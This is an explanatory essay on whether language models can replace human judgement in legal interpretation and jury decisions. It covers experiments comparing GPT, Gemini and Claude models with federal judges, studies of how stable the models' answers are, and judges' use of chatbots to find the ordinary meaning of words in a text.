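# Can AI replace human judgement in legal interpretation and jury decisions?

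## What do judges and jurors decide, and where does judgement come in?

Courts settle disputes and decide criminal charges by applying the law to particular people. Judges do most of this work, but in some countries jurors, ordinary citizens whom a court summons to hear a case, decide whether a defendant is guilty. Language models can now do some of this work too. These are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in prose. Lawyers and judges already use them as assistants, and researchers have asked them to decide whole cases. Whether a model could replace a judge or juror depends above all on how much of a legal decision requires judgement, the capacity to decide well when rules and evidence do not settle the answer.

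### Four tasks in one decision

Law teachers often analyse legal decisions using an example from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. A car plainly breaks the rule, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates does. Later writers added variations, including an ambulance, which Schlag (1999) lists in *No Vehicles in the Park*. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would fine a driver who brought one in to reach a man with a heart attack.

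Suppose a park warden tickets a woman whose bicycle has a small electric motor, and she contests the ticket. The court has to find the facts, here whether she rode through the park, as the warden reports, or along the street outside. It also has to interpret the law, which means working out what a statute, contract, constitution or precedent (an earlier ruling that later courts follow) requires. In this case, it must decide whether "vehicle" covers everything on wheels or only things with engines. Next, the court has to apply the law to the facts. If only engines count, it must decide whether a motor that runs while the rider pedals makes this bicycle a vehicle. If she did break the rule, the court has to choose a sentence, here the size of the fine. In a civil case, where one person sues another, the court's last task is to choose a remedy, such as damages.

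Judgement can come in at each of these points. Two honest witnesses may disagree, a word may have two meanings, and the law may allow a range of fines. The ambulance driver can also be spared a penalty at different stages. The warden may not write a ticket. A judge may read an unstated exception for emergencies into the rule, or may find the driver liable but impose no penalty. Only reading an exception into the rule is legal interpretation, though an onlooker would see the same outcome each time.

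Lawmakers can do some of this work in advance. The park rules of Cabarrus County, North Carolina, define "vehicle" to exclude baby carriages and bicycles without motors but include sleds and pushcarts. Other local rules exempt ambulances by name. Such drafting settles the cases that someone thought of, but Hart's point was that new cases keep arriving. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where deduction cannot supply the answer and somebody must take responsibility for a choice. His contemporary Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled, and asked whether the rule would cover a military truck that stands in the park as a war memorial. Their dispute over what this means for law and morals continues today.

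### Who does which task

A park fine would be very unlikely to go before a jury, but the division of labour is the same as in a serious criminal trial in the United States.

| Task | In the park case | Trial by jury | Trial by judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Did she ride in the park? | Jury | Judge |
| Interpreting the law | Does "vehicle" include bicycles? | Judge, who instructs the jury | Judge |
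| Applying the law to the facts | Is this bicycle a vehicle in that sense? | Jury | Judge |
| Choosing the sentence | How large a fine? | Judge, in most cases | Judge |

Jurors also apply legal tests to facts, as in the third row, though people often describe them only as finders of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court corrected that description in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995). The accused, who dealt in real estate, was charged with making false statements on federal housing-loan forms, some of them through inflated appraisals. The crime requires a "material" statement, roughly one capable of influencing the agency's decision. The trial judge told the jurors that the statements were material and that this point was not theirs to decide. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the judge had violated the Constitution. What the man stated and what decision the agency was trying to make are questions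 of historical fact. Whether the statement mattered to the decision is a mixed question of law and fact, because answering it means applying a legal test to the facts, and American juries have typically answered such questions. Deciding materiality takes judgement, or what the opinion, quoting an earlier case, calls "delicate assessments."

On pure questions of law, by contrast, jurors must follow the judge, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sparf v. United States* (1895). A federal judge in Rhode Island told one jury to apply the rules "whether you agree with them or not" (*Jury Instructions*, U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island). It is hard to check that jurors comply, because an American or English jury gives a general verdict, "guilty" or "not guilty", without reasons. The jury must acquit if a reasonable doubt remains, and it can also acquit a person it believes broke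 the law, which is known as jury nullification.

Many legal systems have no juries. *A Worldwide Perspective on Lay Participation* (Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 195 countries and found that about two-thirds give lay people some part in deciding criminal cases. Those include many countries with mixed courts, where lay people and professional judges decide together. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) describes Japan's system, in which six citizens and three judges decide both guilt and sentence in serious cases, and a majority must include at least one judge. South Korean juries only advise the judge. Norway's last jury gave its verdict in 2019, while 11 of Argentina's 23 provinces had passed laws for criminal jury trials by 2024. Spanish juries, unlike American ones, must give reasons for their verdicts.

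Most cases never reach a jury, even in countries known for jury trials. In England and Wales, volunteer lay magistrates and professional district judges handle about 98 per cent of criminal cases, according to Hans and colleagues. Which cases should go to a jury is also a current political issue. In October 2026 the British government dropped a plan to curb jury trials where the likely jail sentence was under three years, according to The Irish Times, *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). In the same announcement, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), the government kept judge-alone trials for long and technical fraud cases and planned to stop defendants from insisting on a jury for relatively minor crimes.

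Guilty pleas account for 97.7 per cent of the 66,662 American federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* for fiscal year 2025. The count excludes acquittals because it covers only people who received a sentence. For nearly all of these defendants, no jury weighed the evidence and the main decision left to the court was the punishment. An AI judge with power over sentences would therefore affect far more federal defendants than an AI juror would.

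### Rules, standards and two pictures of the judge

The wording of a law affects how much judgement a court needs. A rule fixes the result once the court knows the facts. If the speed limit is 65 miles an hour, a driver doing 66 has broken it, whatever the weather. A standard requires the court to make an evaluation. If the law forbids driving faster than is reasonable, the court has to consider the fog, the traffic and the state of the road. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it. The drawback of a rule is that it fits some cases badly. A careful driver doing 66 on an empty road breaks the speed limit, while a reckless one doing 60 in fog stays within it.

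When a car accident has links to several states, a court must first choose which state's law to apply. Wyoming has a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, which directs the court to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, describe an invented case in which a passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain and other non-economic harm. In one version, the accident happens in Kansas, which caps damages for such harm at $250,000, but the driver and passenger both live in Nebraska, which has no cap. A Wyoming judge has to apply Kansas law, so the passenger gets $250,000. In South Dakota, precedent points to the state where both people live, so she should get the full $750,000.

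But a South Dakota judge who chooses Kansas law may have either misread the law or used the discretion that a standard grants, as Posner and Saran point out. Mistakes are easier to count under a rule, which complicates any comparison of judges and machines based on legal errors. Rules can also require judgement, since the park sign has the form of a rule but doesn't settle whether bicycles are allowed.

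Lawyers also disagree about how judges use their discretion. Formalism is the view that judges decide, or should decide, by legal rules alone. Realism is the view that morals, policy and sympathy also shape rulings. Either view can describe what judges do or what they should do, so someone can believe that sympathy sways judges and wish it didn't. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a war-crimes appeal that separates the two views. In one version, precedent requires the court to uphold the conviction, but the defendant has expressed deep regret for the violence and has since worked for reconciliation. His regret has no bearing on the legal question. A formalist judge upholds the conviction, but a realist judge may be moved by the man's conduct to reverse it.

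Critics often use "formalist" as a term of abuse, but Hart complained that they seldom explained what the offence was. They accused judges of using too much logic. Hart replied that logic does not tell anyone how to interpret a word, and that the real fault is interpreting a general term without regard to social values and consequences. If he is right, a decision-maker could reason without error and still read "vehicle" badly, by fining the ambulance driver. Realists go further and argue that departures from the written law can help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance, which would make it a defect in a judge never to depart from it.

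### How a language model answers a legal question

A language model generates a ruling one fragment of text at a time, rather than by looking up and applying a stored list of legal rules. Its developers start with a very large network of adjustable numbers and, according to Lawfare, train it on billions of documents, including legal texts. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment. Further training then favours responses that are useful as answers. When a user types in the facts of a case, the statute and the two sides' arguments, the model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment, the program selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models first generate lengthy working, in which they may compare precedents or test an argument, and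 then a ruling that can look just like a judicial opinion.

Posner and Saran call this a kind of "statistical rule-following". The phrase is apt, because a system built on prediction can still apply a rule correctly every time. But courts would face two difficulties. First, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that small changes in a question could change the legal interpretations given by the models they tested. Second, the reasons a model prints may not be what produced its ruling, as Posner argued in a 2026 lecture that his university reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Legal realists have said the same of human judges for a century. Posner also argued that models train on the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish, without access to the motives and pressures behind it.

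### Match, improve or decide

Debates about AI in court mix up three questions that need different evidence. One is whether a model can match human decisions. Researchers could give the electric bicycle case to a model and a hundred judges, and see whether the model rules as most of the judges do. This is a question about behaviour, and experiments can answer it, at least for the kinds of case researchers choose.

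Another question is whether a model can make better decisions than people. Agreement with judges cannot establish this, since a perfect imitator would copy their mistakes. The test needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judges, and for much legal work people disagree about what that measure should be. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, contrast tasks that usually have a clear correct answer, such as sorting requests for advice by area of law, with tasks of judgement, on which reasonable people differ. Models have improved enormously since then, but that does not make tasks of judgement any easier to mark. A model that always fines the ambulance driver is more consistent than a bench of judges who sometimes do. Whether it is better depends partly on a moral judgement, which is a decision about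 what ought to be done or what someone deserves, rather than a description or prediction of what others think.

The remaining question is whether a model may have the final say. Someone could accept that a model rules better than the average judge and still deny that it should have the authority to fine a citizen. At a Harvard Law School panel on AI and legal interpretation, the speakers agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter of a dispute, though several thought them useful to judges. In his lecture, Posner says that when a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin" so that people can argue about it. If both rulings are equally good, the model's accuracy is no reason to let it decide, and the only disagreement is over who should have the authority.

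Experiments that compare models with judges or mock jurors mostly measure whether the models match human decisions or the written law. The argument over ordinary meaning, which is what the words of a legal text mean to ordinary speakers, is also about matching, because the right answer is what those speakers understand the words to mean. Whether a model decides better depends partly on whether interpreting law requires moral judgement and whether a machine is capable of it, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what jurors contribute besides weighing evidence, which is also disputed. Other work concerns who should have the final say. The legal scholar Stephen Henderson, who is not the Henderson of *Promises and pitfalls*, argues that people should make consequential legal decisions even if machines would make them better. Related research examines whether the public would accept a machine's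 ruling and whether a judge who must approve one remains in control of it.

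## Do AI models apply the law more faithfully than human judges?

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher. They gave language models the same cases that American federal judges had decided in earlier laboratory studies. In both experiments the written law influenced the models' decisions more than the judges'. In the later experiment GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges followed it 52 per cent of the time. However, nearly all of the judges' departures from the law occurred when they were applying a standard rather than a fixed rule, and the standard may have left them a choice.

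### The war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) adapted a real case for an experiment with 31 federal judges. The case was the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The narrow question on appeal was whether someone who helps an army that commits atrocities must have directed the help specifically towards the crimes to be convicted of aiding them. The judges received the briefs, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling, and had an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction.

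Each judge received one of four versions of the case, which combined one of two real precedents with one of two defendants. One precedent supports the conviction because it holds that specific direction is unnecessary, and the other supports reversal because it requires specific direction. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

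The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction far more often than Horvat's, but none of their written reasons mentioned the defendant's character. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), the same researchers gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools, who responded to the precedent and not to the defendant.

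Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. The gaps they report between the three groups imply the following rates of upholding the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Defiant | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Defiant | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

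Most of the difference between the model and the judges is in the first row, where the precedent supported upholding the conviction of a man who had shown regret. The judges mostly reversed his conviction, and GPT-4o never did. But a model that upheld nearly every conviction would also appear to follow the law in that row, and GPT-4o came fairly close to doing so. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. Overall, about 61% of its rulings agreed with the precedent, compared with roughly 40% of the judges' rulings. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, since appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review and a model could pick up that pattern in training. Precedent did affect GPT-4o's rulings, unlike the judges', but the model often didn't follow it.

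The design may also exaggerate how far the judges departed from the law. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so judges could reject it without breaking any rule. Remorse might also have been legally relevant as evidence of the defendant's intent, though no judge gave that as a reason. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each percentage in the table is based on only a handful of judges.

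The small sample is the least serious of these concerns, because a much larger study found the same thing. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a version of the appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent. In a review, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) call the effect of law in such experiments "puzzlingly weak", but note that few studies have tested it directly.

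### Prompting the model to be a realist

If the judges' departures reflect experience, a model might be able to imitate them. Posner and Saran tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to do so. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. When they told it to consider sympathy because real judges often do, its opinions mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant, and the effect of precedent disappeared.

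Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 story by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. So it could describe how judges with different philosophies might rule, but when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy and rule for itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "realist" it offered policy reasons for the result that the precedent already supported.

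The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. That prompt also made the model follow precedent more closely. Posner and Saran count the effect of character as a step towards how the judges behaved. As they describe the result, however, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful man, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

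Posner and Saran offer two possible reasons the model kept ruling this way. Judges' published opinions leave out sympathy, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn how it influences decisions. Developers may also have trained the model to respect the rule of law. When Posner and Saran asked for a deliberately unethical ruling, they eventually got one, surrounded by disclaimers. Both explanations concern ordinary commercial models, and a developer who wanted a less formalist judge could train a model differently.

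### The car accident

A war crimes appeal is not a typical court case, so the second experiment uses the car accident involving Kansas and Nebraska. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide that case. Kansas caps the passenger's damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. Wyoming's rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota's standard, under its precedents, favors the law of the state where both people live.

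The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident, and whether the driver or the passenger had the more appealing life, for instance as a paramedic rather than a drug dealer. This made eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). The accident happened in one of two states, and the driver and passenger always lived in the other.

In one version of the case, the court sits in Wyoming, the accident happens in Kansas, both people live in Nebraska and the passenger is the sympathetic one. Wyoming's rule leads to Kansas law, which caps the award at $250,000. Sympathy for the passenger favours Nebraska law, which allows the full amount. Posner and Saran ran this version 25 times with GPT-5, which chose Kansas law every time. Only three judges had received it, and one of them chose Kansas law. The other two chose Nebraska law, and both wrote that a "public policy exception" to Wyoming's rule allowed them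 to avoid the cap. Under the study's design, both Nebraska decisions count as departures from the law.

Across all eight versions, GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 32 of 61 cases. Sympathy had no measurable effect on either. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the war crimes case, where sympathy seemed to explain much of what the judges did.

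Posner and Saran ran both experiments on other models too. The table gives each model's year of release.

| Decision-maker | Year | Accident case: followed the law | War crimes case: what moved the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 100% | Precedent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 92% | Precedent; in one setting, also sympathy in reverse |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Not tested | Precedent |
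| GPT-4o | 2024 | 90% | Precedent |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 79% | Precedent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 75% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 50% | Precedent and sympathy |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 50% | Inconsistent between settings |
| Federal judges | – | 52% | Sympathy |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it chose the law of the state where both people lived in every run, whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in. It would have scored 100 per cent if tested only on South Dakota and zero if tested only on Wyoming. GPT-5's score is more impressive because the model had to switch legal tests when the court changed.

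GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised the study's answers in training, though it remains possible. When Posner and Saran gave it the materials and asked which study they came from, it never named the right one, and more than once attributed them to another law professor, Cass Sunstein. A more serious limit is that running one model 200 times is like interviewing the same person 200 times. The runs show that GPT-5 is reliable on eight versions of a single dispute, but other areas of law need their own tests. The newest models in either experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old. On this evidence, later models should do at least as well on cases with a settled answer.

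### What counts as an error

The 52 per cent figure depends heavily on South Dakota, where 48 of the 61 judges sat. Under South Dakota's standard, 22 of the 48 followed the law, compared with 10 of the 13 judges under Wyoming's rule, so 26 of the 29 departures came from South Dakota. Giving the eight versions equal weight raises the judges' score to 61 per cent.

Those 26 judges may not have been wrong. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both people lived as the correct answer, because South Dakota's highest court had applied that state's law in the two local precedents they supplied. But under the standard, a court must consider the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. According to the commentary that the precedents adopted, a shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. Posner and Saran conclude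 that a judge who chose the place of the accident was not necessarily mistaken. They quote one who did so because the crash, the car rental and the passenger's treatment all took place in Kansas.

A factual error, listed in Posner and Saran's appendix, weakens that opinion's case for discretion. The judge also discounted the driver's Nebraska home as possibly the accidental result of a prison term, but the materials said the driver had lived in Nebraska all his life. The appendix also shows that 14 of the 26 judges misapplied the test in a way that discretion can't excuse. They reasoned that the driver and passenger lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, but the test depends on where people lived when the accident happened. Even if every other departure was legitimate, nearly a quarter of all the judges made this mistake. GPT-4o made it too, in 12 of its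 21 departures, but GPT-5 did not.

The judges had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they probably make errors less often in real cases. Still, GPT-5 was better than they were at the narrow skill of reading a legal test and applying it to a case file. Its lead is smaller if some errors are counted as discretion instead, but it doesn't disappear.

It is harder to say why the judges departed from the law. Wyoming has a rule that points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that points to the shared home, so the two laws differ in both form and substance. Klerman and Spamann recognised that the experiment cannot separate these differences. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a summary of the study, reports that judges under the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. They may have done so because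 a standard is loose, or equally because they thought the law of the place of an accident ought to govern it. Separating the causes would require testing a firm rule that favours the shared home and a loose standard that favours the place of the accident. This problem does not affect GPT-5's score, but it weakens the familiar claim that judges follow rules more faithfully than standards, for which the published paper found at best weak evidence.

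Another explanation is that the judges disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of their cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. In a 2021 working paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges unexpectedly chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. The passenger's injuries were gruesome, and Posner and Saran suggest that South Dakota's standard gave judges "cover" for doing justice. The sample is too small to confirm this explanation.

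If they are right, the judges may have had good reason for their decisions. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. Courts in other states had already struck down similar laws. A realist could say that the judges sensed the law was turning against such caps, while a model that applied the cap faithfully would have kept applying it until someone else abolished it.

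But a departure from the law is harder to defend when the judge hides the reason for it, even if the outcome is fair. The two judges in Wyoming named the cap and claimed an exception, so the driver's lawyers could have challenged that claim on appeal. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law when the design called for Kansas law and the cap, and none of them mentioned the cap. If they did so to be fair, their opinions gave the driver no stated reason to challenge. GPT-4o was more open here, citing Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason in a third of its departures.

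This defence is weaker for some laws. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the statute told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical program, not a language model, predicted that risk much better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by about 42 per cent with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also weighed public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which the statute excluded. Their errors could be counted because the statute set a single measurable criterion. Posner and Saran reply that few important laws do this, and that bending an unpopular statute may help courts keep the public's confidence.

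Posner and Saran's main argument against the model is that it resembles law students, which they think decisively contradicts the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. But students' lack of experience doesn't mean that professionals are better in every way the two groups differ. Experience might teach judges when a rule does harm, or it might teach them that they can get away with ignoring one. The experiment can't show which of these explains the difference, and counting rulings can't settle the moral question of whether sympathy for Horvat was wisdom or bias.

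### When law and justice conflict

Posner and Saran's cases test whether sympathy distracts a decision-maker from following the law. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) asked what happens when following a rule would be unjust. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, they used short written scenarios to compare GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) with lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

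People gave some weight to the rule and some to the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts about sympathy, or a request to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people.

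In these experiments, the models followed the law because someone told them to and set it aside when told to, which suggests that their formalism was not inherent. A court could therefore get either kind of decision by choosing its instructions, and whoever wrote them would decide in advance how to resolve a conflict between law and fairness that human judges weigh case by case. The models did not take the middle course of keeping to a rule when the result is somewhat unfair but departing from it when the result is too unfair.

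The same rigidity appears outside court. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which one party to a contract falls into real hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. Henderson is also concerned with mercy, which involves leniency towards someone in the wrong.

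Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among the models' decisions than among people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences differed less from one another than the judges' did. Defendants have good reason to want this consistency, because a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. That test has a weakness, since anyone who always gives a middling sentence will be close to the average, even in a case that calls for an unusual one.

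### The same question twice

Consistency is the strongest argument for an AI judge, and GPT-5's 200 correct answers are good evidence of it. Older models did worse on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals in which three judges had split two to one. They used a model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models from 2024 about each case 20 times, in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

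Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that does not allow a temperature of zero, gave conflicting answers to 14 of the 50 questions the researchers tried. The cause is uncertain, but it may be tiny rounding differences between the computers that run the models, which can change the result when an answer is close. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 war crimes runs on GPT-4o with settings meant to reproduce the earlier answers, 24 came out differently.

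A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and found no unsound analysis. The answers conflicted because the model gave the same arguments different weight on different runs. For example, when asked whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, each model answered yes on some runs and no on others. Professional judges had also split on all these cases, so the instability appeared where the law leaves room for judgement, while the accident case was built to have a correct answer. The study also has no human comparison, because it did not ask judges the same question 20 times.

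Litigants would still have a grievance if a model's answer varied from run to run. The paper cites James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a child custody question with a coin toss. A court could avoid visible inconsistency by running the model many times and taking the majority answer, but a split of eleven to nine would show only that the case was close.

Even a perfectly stable model would not settle which answer is right, because another model may be just as stable and give a different answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which several models advised a client on whether to break a contract. All of them correctly calculated the point at which breaking it would pay. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1, also from 2025, did so 3.9 per cent of the time. This was advice and not a ruling, but a court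 that relied on one model could likewise treat every party consistently and still reach a result that might depend on which company's model it had bought.

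## Can an AI model settle what a legal text means?

Many disputes over legal texts depend on ordinary meaning, the sense that the words have for ordinary speakers. American judges often start there, because the people who have to follow a rule will read it that way. Ordinary meaning is a fact about how people use words, which language models are trained to predict, so a model might be able to identify it. Models have given fairly consistent answers when asked for the general sense of a phrase, but they are less dependable when asked whether a doubtful case falls within it. Two models can give opposite answers about such a case, and someone still has to decide which model to ask and what to ask it.

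### The trampoline

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the best-known attempt in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap, and a lawsuit followed over a child's injury. Snell's insurance policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word, and the insurer refused to cover him.

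The trial judge compared dictionary definitions and held that the work was not landscaping. Newsom found the dictionaries less helpful. A definition that requires plants and other natural features excludes paths and accent lights, and one that requires making a place look better excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Newsom had once regraded his own yard for that reason and had considered it landscaping. The photographs of Snell's trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted deciding by instinct.

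One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT's definition was changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths, fences and water features among the examples. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. He was wary of accepting an answer because he already agreed with it, so he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, which went against his reaction to the photographs. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a less definite answer. None of this affected the outcome. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

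Newsom argues for consulting models mainly because of the text they train on. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on between 400 and 500 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, while the editors of Merriam-Webster's dictionary work from a collection of more than 70 million words. Models can also use context to tell a baseball bat from the animal. They cost little, and a judge can publish every question and answer, as Newsom did, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He would prefer to survey the public, but no court has the time or money. He thinks corpus linguistics, which counts how people use a word in a large collection of texts, leaves too much discretion to whoever assembles the collection.

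Newsom proposed models as one aid alongside dictionaries, and he raised objections himself. One was that models invent facts. He thought this was less of a danger with general questions about usage than with questions that have one specific answer, and added that lawyers mislead courts too. Another was that training data leaves out speech that stays offline, so models may misrepresent groups whose speech rarely reaches the internet.

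### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom returned to the subject about three months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), another Eleventh Circuit case. Joseph Deleon had robbed a cashier at gunpoint without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. Earlier Eleventh Circuit rulings had applied that increase to robbers who held people at gunpoint. Newsom accepted that those rulings bound him but argued that the court had misread the phrase. His colleague Robin Rosenbaum agreed, and counted at least five other federal appeals courts that read it more narrowly and four that read it broadly.

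As far as Newsom knew, no reputable dictionary defines the phrase "physically restrained". Rosenbaum looked up each word and combined the definitions. Newsom thought that worked here, but pointed out that it would fail for a phrase like "white noise". He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" ten times each, in a new chat each time. The wording varied, but all 30 answers described tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with some object.

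The variation in the models' answers worried Newsom at first, because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time. He came to see it as a point in the models' favour. If someone could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, their answers would also differ in their details but share a "common core", which Newsom considers the ordinary meaning.

Ten answers from Claude are less like a survey than they seem, because they all come from one model, whereas a survey of thirty people samples thirty speakers. As Newsom explains, chatbots vary their wording partly because their default settings add some randomness. The variation in their answers is therefore weak evidence of how much people differ.

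Even if the answers share a core meaning, it may also leave hard cases unresolved. One of Claude's answers counted blocking someone's path as physical restraint, but most of the others did not mention it. The question comes up in real robbery cases. In one that Rosenbaum cites, a robber waved a gun and blocked the doors of a bank, and the appeals court upheld the longer sentence. In another, one robber pointed a gun while a second stood by the exit, and a different appeals court rejected the longer sentence.

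### Reading a contract by probabilities

Newsom read the models' answers as prose. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had proposed a more exact method, which they call generative interpretation. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) describe the method to criticise it in *Generative Misinterpretation*. The method suits narrow questions about a contract, such as whether "other affiliates" means only companies that already exist.

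One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is a prenuptial agreement that refers to "the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". The spouses disagreed about whether this meant the first petition or the most recent one. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to Davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and asked which date determines the number of full years of marriage if someone files a petition, withdraws it, and a new petition follows a few years later.

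Where its answer had to name a filing, Davinci-003 gave "second" a probability of 94.72 per cent and "first" 0.68 per cent, leaving 4.6 per cent for everything else. An interpreter can then add evidence from outside the contract, such as sworn statements, and see how the probabilities change.

The 94.72 per cent is the chance that this model, given this question, would produce the word "second". It is not the share of English speakers who would read the clause that way, or the probability that the couple meant it. Arbel and Hoffman warn against taking such figures literally, and think that whether new evidence raises or lowers a figure is more informative than its size. They present the method as a cheap aid for courts with few resources, and do not want models to make the final decision.

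*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, used the park sign as its test and asked whether "vehicle" covers particular objects, such as a bicycle. Newsom noticed that his approach differs from theirs. He prefers to ask for a word's general meaning, as he would look it up in a dictionary, and suspects that asking ChatGPT directly about the trampoline was a mistake. But a general definition leaves the judge to decide whether the trampoline fits it, which was the hard part of the case. Asking about the particular object is more useful, but it is also where a model's answers most need checking against people's. Kevin Tobia's 2020 survey, *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, did the more laborious work of asking ordinary citizens how they understand legal texts.

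### When steady answers conflict

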